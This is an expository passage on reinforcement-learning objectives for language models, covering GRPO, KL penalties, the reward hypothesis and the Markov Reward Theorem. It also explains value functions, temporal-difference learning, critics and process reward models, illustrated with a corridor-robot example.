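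Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, doesn't use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that methods for training language models can have different objectives when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the basic policy gradient maximises p itself, and an idealised version of GRPO maximises arcsin √p. Rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model only on its correct answers, maximises something close to log p. Shen and colleagues' claim that all policy-gradient methods for language models optimise the same expected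 reward therefore isn't quite right for such rewards.

For a single question, all three functions rank models the same way, because they all rise with p. For several questions, the rankings can differ. Suppose one model answers each of two questions correctly half the time, while another has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The uneven model has the higher average p, 0.55 against 0.5, but the even one has the higher average log p. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. They also point out that a model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would be best under all of them.

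Designers sometimes deliberately choose a different objective. Pass@K counts a question as solved if at least one of K attempts is correct, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With K = 4, the even model scores 0.94 and the uneven one 0.80. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) finds that existing methods which adjust GRPO's advantages to optimise Pass@K implicitly maximise a surrogate reward.

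A policy that maximises J can still miss the intended goal. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 60% to 40%, and the designer wants the model's probabilities to reflect that. With a 0/1 reward, always answering A earns 0.6 on average, while answering A 60% of the time earns 0.52, so training pushes the model towards complete confidence. *SanSi* (2026) describes this problem and subtracts from the reward the probability the model assigned to its answer. In expectation, training then follows a scoring rule whose score is highest when the model's probabilities match the target ones.

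### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Many language models train on the scores of a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences. A policy that maximises those scores alone can find strange responses that the reward model overrates. Developers have therefore usually subtracted a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, often a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

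J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's responses. It is 0 if the policy and the reference model give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model gives all responses the same probability, the KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus, apart from a constant.

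For any β above 0, this objective has exactly one best policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r(x, y) and putting the result back into the objective gives, for each prompt,

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

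The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is 0 only if π equals π*, so every other policy does worse than π*.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three correct (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The formula gives the following probabilities.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Best with β = 1 | Best with β = 0.2 | Limit as β → 0 |
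|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.199 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.322 | 0.437 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.358 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.003 | 0 |

A smaller β moves more probability to the correct responses, but their proportions relative to each other stay the same. Without the penalty, every policy that gives only correct responses has J = 1, including one that always gives response 1. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference. It also limits what training can achieve, because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a response with probability 0 under the reference stays at 0 whatever its reward. Language models rarely give a probability of exactly 0, but the probability of a long response can be extremely close to 0.

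The tie-break works less well when the model can't represent the best policy exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates. One is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference's proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives response 3 with probability 0.88. The second ranks higher once β is below about 0.06. Dymetman argues that this effect explains why training on 0/1 rewards often improves a model's first answer while reducing the variety of its correct answers. His evidence is this calculation and a toy experiment, so the explanation is plausible but not established for large models.

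The penalty also makes the reward harder to distinguish from the objective. Shen and colleagues note that PPO usually adds the penalty to the reward for each token, while GRPO subtracts it from the objective as a separate term. In the PPO version, the reward signal depends on the policy's own probabilities, so no reward function of the form R(s, a, s′) could produce it.

### How current training differs

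Many tasks no longer need a reward model because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Bista gives these automatic checks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models between 2024 and 2026.

Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, calls this common practice and says that it permits freer updates without destabilising training or causing over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, GRPO without a penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse, with errors increasing during training. This does not directly contradict *Olmo 3*, because the experiment trained models from scratch and its penalty kept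 the policy close to the one that had just generated the data, not to an original reference model.

The method in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* keeps a penalty but resets the reference to the current policy after each round. This restrains the change in each round but sets no limit on the total change. If every round reached its optimum, the factors exp(r/β) would multiply, so five rounds with β = 1 would produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.2.

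*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger departure. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models with GRPO, for example for mathematics and coding. Simple rules or test cases scored the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, the policy network itself acted as the judge, guided by written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trained its judging as well. DeepSeek then combined more than ten of these specialists into one model by minimising a weighted sum of divergences:

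Σ wᵢ × KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is the i-th specialist and wᵢ its weight. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous version, and its objective contains no reward at all. The rewards affect the final model only through the specialists that they trained.

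## Whether every goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives, the reward. Whether this "reward hypothesis" is true depends on what counts as a goal. If it is true, designers never need constraints, risk measures or other special objectives, because some reward function could express the same goal.

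### A goal as one desired policy

The hypothesis holds trivially if the goal is for the agent to follow one particular deterministic policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a reward function for this case, which is +1 if the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise.

This works for processes that never end, but it can fail in the corridor, where disobeying once may give the robot more time to collect rewards. Suppose the desired policy goes left from cell 2, right from cell 3 and left from cell 4. Obeying in cell 2 ends the episode at once, with a return of 1. A robot that disobeys there gets −1, but it can then move between cells 3 and 4 forever, obeying every time, for a return of −1 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Giving 0 for obeying and −1 for disobeying, instead of +1 and −1, solves the problem.

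Even then, the reward function is of little use, because to write it the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is usually what the agent was supposed to learn. A single desired policy also gives no ranking of the others. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also favour better imperfect policies over worse ones. For example, if a robot's task is only to reach a certain square, the task doesn't rank standing still above walking into a fire.

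### Sets and rankings of policies

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward function expresses a set if all the acceptable policies have the same expected return from the start and every other policy has a lower one. A Markov reward function depends only on the current step, not on earlier ones. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes some goals that no Markov reward function can express.

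Their simplest example has two states, A and B, and two actions, 1 and 2. Suppose that either action takes the agent to the other state, so that it alternates between A and B whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in A, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards in B. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and the other three policies have similar names. Starting from A, the expected returns are:

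| Policy | Expected return × (1 − γ²) |
|---|---|
| π₁₁ | x₁ + γy₁ |
| π₁₂ | x₁ + γy₂ |
| π₂₁ | x₂ + γy₁ |
| π₂₂ | x₂ + γy₂ |

Whatever the rewards are, therefore,

J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂) = J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁)

Now suppose the designer accepts every policy except π₂₂. If π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ are all optimal, they have the same expected return. The equation implies that π₂₂ has this return too, so it is also optimal.

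A less strict designer might let the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as they all beat π₂₂. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 achieves this, giving returns of about 10 for π₁₁, 5.3 for π₁₂, 4.7 for π₂₁ and 0 for π₂₂. But no reward function can meet even this looser requirement for the goal "take a different action in each state", where only π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable. Both would need higher returns than π₁₁ and π₂₂, which is impossible because the equation gives the two pairs the same total.

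The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum of rewards. The policy determines only the weights, which are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent makes each transition. Policies with overlapping behaviour therefore have related returns. Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another goal that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward can express it if the state includes the previous action, since the designer can then reward the agent for repeating that action.

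Another of their examples is less troubling. If the corridor robot goes left from cell 2, no reward function can make one plan for cells 3 and 4 better than another, because the robot's behaviour is the same either way.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express, and the share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, but it requires a model of the environment. A goal may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both.

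### Preferences over histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that defining a goal as a policy leaves the agent too little to work out. They instead define a goal as a preference over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries, which produce different histories with given probabilities. A designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onward, the first always produces the better lottery.

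John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already worked out, in the 1940s, when such preferences amount to maximising an expected number. They required four axioms, which apply to any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they find A at least as good as C.
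- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if the person ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value is higher for preferred lotteries. In the corridor, a designer who uses the return as utility is indifferent between reaching the left exit for certain and having a 12.3% chance of reaching the right exit and otherwise getting nothing, because 0.123 × 8.1 ≈ 1.

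These four axioms are already enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on the whole history. For a step t that follows history h, let the reward be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h)

Here h · t is the history h with t added at the end. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. The designer who wants the robot to pass through cell 3 an even number of times can give an even number utility 0 and an odd number utility −1. The robot's reward is then −1 for the first entry into cell 3, +1 for the second, −1 for the third, and so on. Computing this reward requires remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. Bowling and colleagues note that, in general, rewards defined this way require a complete memory of the past, and that an agent with limited resources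 may be unable to compute them.

### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues therefore add an axiom, temporal γ-indifference, that allows the reward to depend only on the current step. Putting a step t in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, which depends only on t. To state this without assuming that preferences have numerical strengths, the axiom compares two lotteries. For any A, B and t, the person must be indifferent between

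- t followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses, and the axiom means the person doesn't mind which of the two futures the extra step delays.

According to the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

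u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with u = 0 for the empty history. The main part of the proof is short. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t by itself, and apply the fifth axiom with A as the history h and B as the empty history. The two lotteries must have the same expected utility:

u(t · h)/(1 + γ(t)) = r(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1 + γ(t))

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula, which is the usual relation Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁ except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The five axioms don't require γ to be constant.

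The preferences of the designer who counts visits to cell 3 violate the fifth axiom. Entering cell 3 reverses every preference about what should follow, so u(t · h) = −1 − u(h), which would require γ(t) = −1. The goal "take a different action in each state" fails for a similar reason, because the first action determines which second action is better.

Bowling and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also give an algorithm that constructs the rewards and discount factors from a person's choices between lotteries. The proof is therefore reliable, but it doesn't show whether people's actual goals satisfy the axioms.

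Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier added three other conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each stronger than the one before:

| Added condition | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness: the past doesn't affect preferences about the future | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with any positive m(t) |
| Additivity, which lets the agent optimise separate parts independently | Plain sum of rewards |
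| Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) |

Memorylessness is essentially the fifth axiom without the upper limit of 1 on the discount factor. Path-obliviousness suits chess or tennis, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

### How reward differs from utility

A utility belongs to a whole history and a reward to one step, so a designer can't safely change them in the same ways. Adding 2 to the utility of every history changes no preference. If we add 2 to every reward in the corridor, the direct route right returns 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 × 12 = 13.52, but shuttling between cells 2 and 3 forever returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the best policy never leaves. Multiplying all the utilities or all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless.

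Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 has meaning only when there is a rule for combining rewards and another for deriving preferences from the totals. Bowling and colleagues chose one such pair of rules, and Abel and Ho point out that others are possible. For example, a designer might not agree that a policy is better whenever its total reward stays higher from some point onward, since that point could be a million years away.

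### Goals that violate the axioms

**Completeness.** Some things may be impossible to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) mentions happiness and justice, an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a small bonus, while someone who can't compare them may remain undecided. A reward function can represent indifference but not the inability to compare. The agent still has to act, but its choice need not reflect the designer's preference.

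Transitivity rules out a goal under which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A. Few people would defend such a goal, though a committee that decides by majority vote can end up with one. Psychologists have found that people's choices violate the axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that the theorem is about goals, and that people may pursue their goals badly.

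**Risk.** Independence excludes only some risk-sensitive objectives, although Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan state the claim without that restriction. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward is sensitive to risk but satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Offered 4 for certain or a 50% chance of 10, the agent takes the 4 if it has nothing so far, since √4 = 2 is more than ½√10 ≈ 1.58. If it already has 100, it gambles, since the expected square root is about 10.24 with the gamble and 10.20 without. Past rewards affect the choice, so this goal violates the fifth axiom. Adding the running total to the state solves the problem.

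Skalse and Abate prove a general version for a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive factor and a constant. No second reward function can therefore turn the return into its square root or logarithm. They also exclude the exponential utility 1 − exp(−αG), another standard model of risk aversion. However, it fits the Markov Reward Theorem if G is an undiscounted total of non-negative rewards, because putting a reward r in front gives

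u(t · h) = (1 − exp(−αr)) + exp(−αr)u(h)

The discount factor is exp(−αr), which varies with the reward. A Markov reward can therefore express this kind of caution only if the discount factor is allowed to vary.

Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulties of a variance penalty to the fifth axiom and recommend a richer state. A richer state can be enough to make the right policy optimal, but a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. Suppose the objective is the mean return minus three times the variance. A certain return of 1 then beats a certain return of 0. If each is mixed equally with a certain 0, the first becomes a coin toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The second is still a certain 0 and scores 0, so the ranking reverses, which independence forbids. No reward function can reproduce these rankings, however much the agent remembers.

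Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on averages can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the corridor robot may take at most two steps on average. Going right breaks this limit, so going left is better. But an equal mixture of right and left stays within the limit and is better than going left for certain. This violates independence, because mixing each option equally with going left reverses the preference between them. Continuity also fails. The equal mixture is better than going left, which is better than going right, but no lottery between the equal mixture and going right is exactly as good as going left, because any extra chance of going right breaks the limit.

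Some designers want safety to come before everything else. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, model this with an outcome so bad that no benefit can justify even a tiny increase in its probability. Such a preference violates only the continuity axiom. They replace the single reward with a pair of numbers and compare policies first by the probability of disaster, using ordinary reward only to break ties. Unlike a constraint on averages, this method never requires the agent to randomise.

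In a known environment, a large penalty can often produce the same behaviour. If the trapdoor in cell 4 catches the robot 30% of the time, a penalty of more than about 17.3 for falling makes it go left. If the chance is one in a thousand, however, the penalty must be about 7,880, and no single finite penalty is large enough for every probability. A robot that put safety strictly first would give up any amount of reward to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon.

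A designer may have several objectives, such as making an autonomous taxi safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards. Judging each policy by its worst score is a common alternative that doesn't meet this condition. Suppose two policies score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two objectives. Both have a worst score of 0, but choosing between them by coin toss gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), and so a worst score of 0.5. The worst-score rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both policies, which no weighted sum can do.

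Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions to keep options open, such as "always be able to return to the start". Suppose a door between cells 3 and 4 lets the robot through only to the right. A designer who knows this can penalise going through the door, but that penalty would make no sense if the door opened both ways. Each known environment has a suitable reward function, but no single function works in all of them. Bowling and colleagues assume, before stating any axioms, that goals are preferences over histories. Instructions to keep options open conflict with this assumption, because the history "2, 3, 4, 5" is the same whether or not the robot could have turned back.

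### Alternatives to a single reward

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the policy rankings that each can produce. A reward machine, for instance, adds a small memory that determines which reward function currently applies. Linear temporal logic states conditions on whole trajectories, such as "eventually reach cell 5 and never enter cell 1". Each can express some tasks that the other can't, and average reward can express some that neither can. Ranking all policies directly is the most expressive method, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical algorithm can optimise such rankings in general. They found no method that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise.

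A discounted objective can express some preferences that average reward cannot, so Abel and Ho's comparison oversimplifies when it lists average reward as more expressive than ordinary Markov reward. Suppose one corridor robot always goes right, while another tosses a coin in cell 3 and otherwise goes right. Both are sure to end up in cell 5, so they have the same long-run average reward whatever the rewards are. A discounted objective can prefer the robot that always goes right.

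*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) offers a more fundamental reply, accepting the Markov Reward Theorem but questioning its scope. It argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed process from the pursuit of a fixed objective. A bacterium regulates its temperature and acidity within its lifetime, but the terminal goal these activities serve operates across generations.

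The restrictions matter most to designers when a program has to learn the reward from people. Subramani and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods assume the goal has a Markov form. If a person's goal depends on the past, on an average limit or on what the agent could have done, these methods will still produce a reward function, but that function may rank policies differently from the person.

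## Value functions: predictions of future reward

A robot in cell 3 of the corridor gets a reward of 0 whichever way it moves, so the reward function gives no reason to prefer one move. The objective function ranks only whole policies. A value function predicts how much reward will follow from each cell, so the robot can use it to choose a move.

### State values, action values and advantages

The value function of a policy π gives the return that an agent can expect from each state onward if it follows π:

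V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action-value function, Q, gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and follows π after that:

Q^π(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The advantage function is the difference between the two:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

V is the average of Q over the actions that π might choose, so a policy's own advantages average to 0. V* and Q* are the values under the best policy. Several policies may tie for best, but they all have the same V* and Q*.

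For the corridor with γ = 0.9, the table compares the best policy, which goes right everywhere, with a policy that tosses a fair coin in every cell.

| Cell | V* | Q* left | Q* right | V coin toss | Q coin toss, left | Q coin toss, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 8.1 | 2.37 | 1 | 3.74 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.29 | 9 | 4.16 | 2.13 | 6.18 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.1 | 10 | 6.87 | 3.74 | 10 |

Four of the six moves have a reward of 0, but their Q* values range from 7.29 to 9. Going left from cell 3 is worth 7.29 because the robot can still turn round in cell 2, whose value of 8.1 is discounted by one step. Going left from cell 2 has an advantage of 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 under the best policy. No action has a positive advantage under the best policy, because then the policy could be improved. Under the coin-toss policy, going right has a positive advantage in every cell.

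### The Bellman equations

Working out a value by listing every possible trajectory is hopeless in all but the smallest problems. The Bellman equations avoid this by relating each state's value to the values of the states that can come next. They follow from the relation Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking the expectation of both sides, starting from state s, gives

V^π(s) = E[rₜ + γV^π(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s]

V^π(sₜ₊₁) can replace Gₜ₊₁ because of the Markov property: once the next state is known, the earlier past makes no difference to what follows. Written out in full, the equation is

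V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

For the coin toss, this gives one equation per cell:

V(2) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × V(3)

V(3) = ½ × 0.9 × V(2) + ½ × 0.9 × V(4)

V(4) = ½ × 0.9 × V(3) + ½ × 10

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives V(3) = 2.475 + 0.405 × V(3), so V(3) ≈ 4.16. Substituting V(3) into those two equations gives the other two values.

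The best policy takes the best action instead of averaging over actions, so its equations have a maximum in place of the average:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

Q*(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)]

Linear algebra can't solve these equations directly because they contain a maximum. Value iteration starts with any guess, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats. If the guess for cells 2, 3 and 4 is 0, 0 and 0, the first pass gives 1, 0 and 10, the second 1, 9 and 10, and the third 8.1, 9 and 10, which is V*. As Murphy explains, each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, so the method converges to V* from any starting guess if γ is below 1.

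Each round of policy iteration computes the values of the current policy and then switches to the action with the highest Q in each state. The new policy is never worse than the old one. In the corridor example, one round turns the coin-toss policy into the best policy.

### Temporal-difference learning

Both methods require the dynamics. A robot that doesn't know them can learn values from experience instead, by temporal-difference (TD) learning:

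1. Start with a guess V(s) for every state, with 0 for terminal states.
2. In state s, act according to the policy, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Compute the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is how far the old estimate was from a new one based on what has just happened.
4. Move the estimate part of the way, V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ, where η is the learning rate.
5. Continue from s′.

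Suppose the robot goes right every time, with η = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0.

| After run | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The first run changes only the estimate for cell 4, where the robot received the reward. Each later run extends the change back by one cell, because each cell's estimate is updated using the estimate for the next cell. Murphy calls this bootstrapping.

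Monte Carlo estimation instead updates at the end of the run, moving each estimate towards the return that followed. After one run it would give 4.05, 4.5 and 5. It is faster here because every run is identical. When returns vary a lot, Monte Carlo estimates are noisy, and TD learning often needs less data. Intermediate methods use several real rewards and then an estimate of the rest. A setting called λ controls the mixture, from the one-step TD method above (λ = 0) to Monte Carlo (λ = 1).

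In large problems, a neural network has to estimate the value function, and TD learning may then diverge. Murphy points out that the TD update isn't gradient descent on any objective function, because the target r + γV(s′) changes whenever the network does.

TD learning as described evaluates a given policy. Q-learning adapts it to find the best one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

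Because of the maximum, the estimates approach Q* even if the robot moves at random, as long as it keeps trying every action in every cell and the learning rate shrinks suitably. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, became famous in 2015 for outperforming people at various Atari games.

### A locked door

Suppose somebody locks the door to cell 5, so that moving right from cell 4 now leaves the robot where it is, with a reward of 0. The reward function is still correct, because entering cell 5 would still earn a reward of 10, but every value that depended on reaching cell 5 is now wrong.

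| Cell | Old V* | Return now, under the old policy | New V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 |

A robot that acts on its old Q* values walks to cell 4 and pushes the locked door forever, because those values are 10 for going right and only 8.1 for going left. Adding the lock to its model doesn't help if it looks only one step ahead and uses the old values after that. The value of pushing and staying in cell 4 is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is still more than 8.1. The robot has to replan by solving the Bellman equations again with the same rewards and the new dynamics. The new values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the best policy is now to go left everywhere.

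A robot that kept learning would also get away from the door eventually. With Q-learning and η = 0.5, each push reduces its estimate for going right from cell 4 by 5%. After the fifth push the estimate is 7.74, and the robot turns back. But it still has its old estimates for cell 3, so it goes straight back to the door. It must correct several estimates before it leaves through cell 1.

Values can also become wrong when the policy changes. The value of 8.1 for cell 2 is far too high for a robot that chooses its moves by tossing a coin, which can expect 2.37. Values also depend on the discount factor. With γ = 1, both moves from cell 3 are worth 10, because the robot can always turn round later. Choosing an action with the highest Q* is then no longer safe, because a robot that breaks ties badly could move back and forth forever.

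A value is a forecast, so anyone can test it by running the policy and adding up the rewards. Nothing that happens in the corridor can prove the reward of 10 for entering cell 5 false, because that number doesn't predict anything. The reward function can still be a mistake, for example if the designer really wanted the robot to leave through cell 1.

### Critics in language-model training

When PPO trains a language model, the critic is a value function. It takes the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward the finished response will get if the current model completes it. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

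A reward model scores a finished response, while a critic predicts that score before the response is finished. The two are easy to confuse because both are usually neural networks that read text and output a number. If the reward model overrates flattery, a perfectly accurate critic will predict high scores for flattering responses.

PPO uses the critic to compute advantages. In the simplest version, which Patel describes, a token's advantage is the reward for the whole response minus the critic's prediction just before that token. The critic can only approximate the true values, because exact predictions would require evaluating every possible continuation, and the model whose behaviour it predicts keeps changing during training.

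GRPO can do without a critic because the average reward of its group of responses is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the prompt. If three of eight responses are correct, the estimate is 0.375. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every token in a correct response has an advantage of 0.625, and every token in a wrong one has −0.375. This avoids training a second network, but GRPO has no value estimate for any point after the prompt. If a response contains a mistake that is later corrected, GRPO reinforces the mistake as much as the correction.

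In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) reintroduce the critic in a more accurate form. They argue that an ordinary critic has to infer from an unfinished response both the right answer and how the model will continue. Their critic is also given other responses by the same model to the same problem, each with its reward. Only the critic receives this extra material, so the model being trained doesn't need it in use.

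The critic's input must not include the rest of the response it is evaluating. Manvi and colleagues tested a critic whose input included the whole response and its reward. Its training loss was zero, but its values did not correlate with those of their main critic. It had copied the final reward to every token, which makes every advantage zero.

To measure accuracy, they took nine points in each of 16 responses and let the model continue eight times from each point. They then compared the average reward of the continuations from each point with the critics' predictions. The new critic more than halved the squared error in every part of the response. In the middle third, where prediction was hardest, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.12.

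They then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 1,024 sampled responses, using PPO with two settings of λ. At λ = 0.99, the advantage is close to the final reward minus the critic's prediction. At λ = 0, it is the change in predicted value from one token to the next, so training relies almost entirely on the critic. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
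|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| With other responses in view | 16.56% | 29.27% |

The model scored 9.48% before training and 18.96% after GRPO. The comparison with GRPO favors the new method, because its critic had also learned from a large set of earlier responses that GRPO did not use. The comparison between the critics is fairer, since both had that data, and it suggests that critics have been of little use for language models because they were inaccurate. However, Manvi and colleagues tested only one small model on mathematics, with a critic that they trained once and did not update.

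### Process reward models

Unlike an outcome reward model, which scores only the whole solution, a process reward model scores each step. Many process reward models are value functions, despite their name. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the term both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

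A step's correctness can differ a great deal from its effect on the chance of success. Restating the problem is correct but doesn't make success more likely, and another correct step may lead to a calculation the model can't finish. A wrong step may hardly matter if the model usually corrects the mistake.

The difference comes from the labels used in training. People can mark each step as correct or not, but this is expensive. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labels with automatic ones. They took a partial solution, had a language model (the "completer") finish it eight times, and checked the final answers. They describe two kinds of label:

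- The soft label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer.
- The hard label is 1 if at least one completion does, and 0 otherwise.

The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of V under the completer's policy for the text up to and including the step. It also estimates Q for the step, because adding the step leads to only one possible next state and no reward arrives before the end. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) states that such labels estimate the state value.

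Shao and colleagues trained their process reward model on the hard labels because these fitted a standard language-modelling setup. A hard label also estimates a value, but for a more capable policy that gets eight attempts and has a perfect checker to pick out a correct one. The chance that the label is 1 is the completer's Pass@8, which is 57% if a single completion succeeds 10% of the time and 99.6% if it succeeds 50% of the time, so hard labels barely distinguish a fairly promising step from an excellent one.

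Like any value, these labels depend on the policy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes each label as a function of the policy that generates the completions. A stronger completer may give the same step a higher label. *SCAN* (2025) treats the mismatch between labels and correctness as noise and attributes it mainly to the completer's limitations. The mismatch is noise only if the label is supposed to measure correctness, and the label may still be an accurate estimate of what this completer will achieve.

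*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses separate labels for whether the current step is correct and for the chance of reaching the right answer. Another language model supplies the correctness labels.

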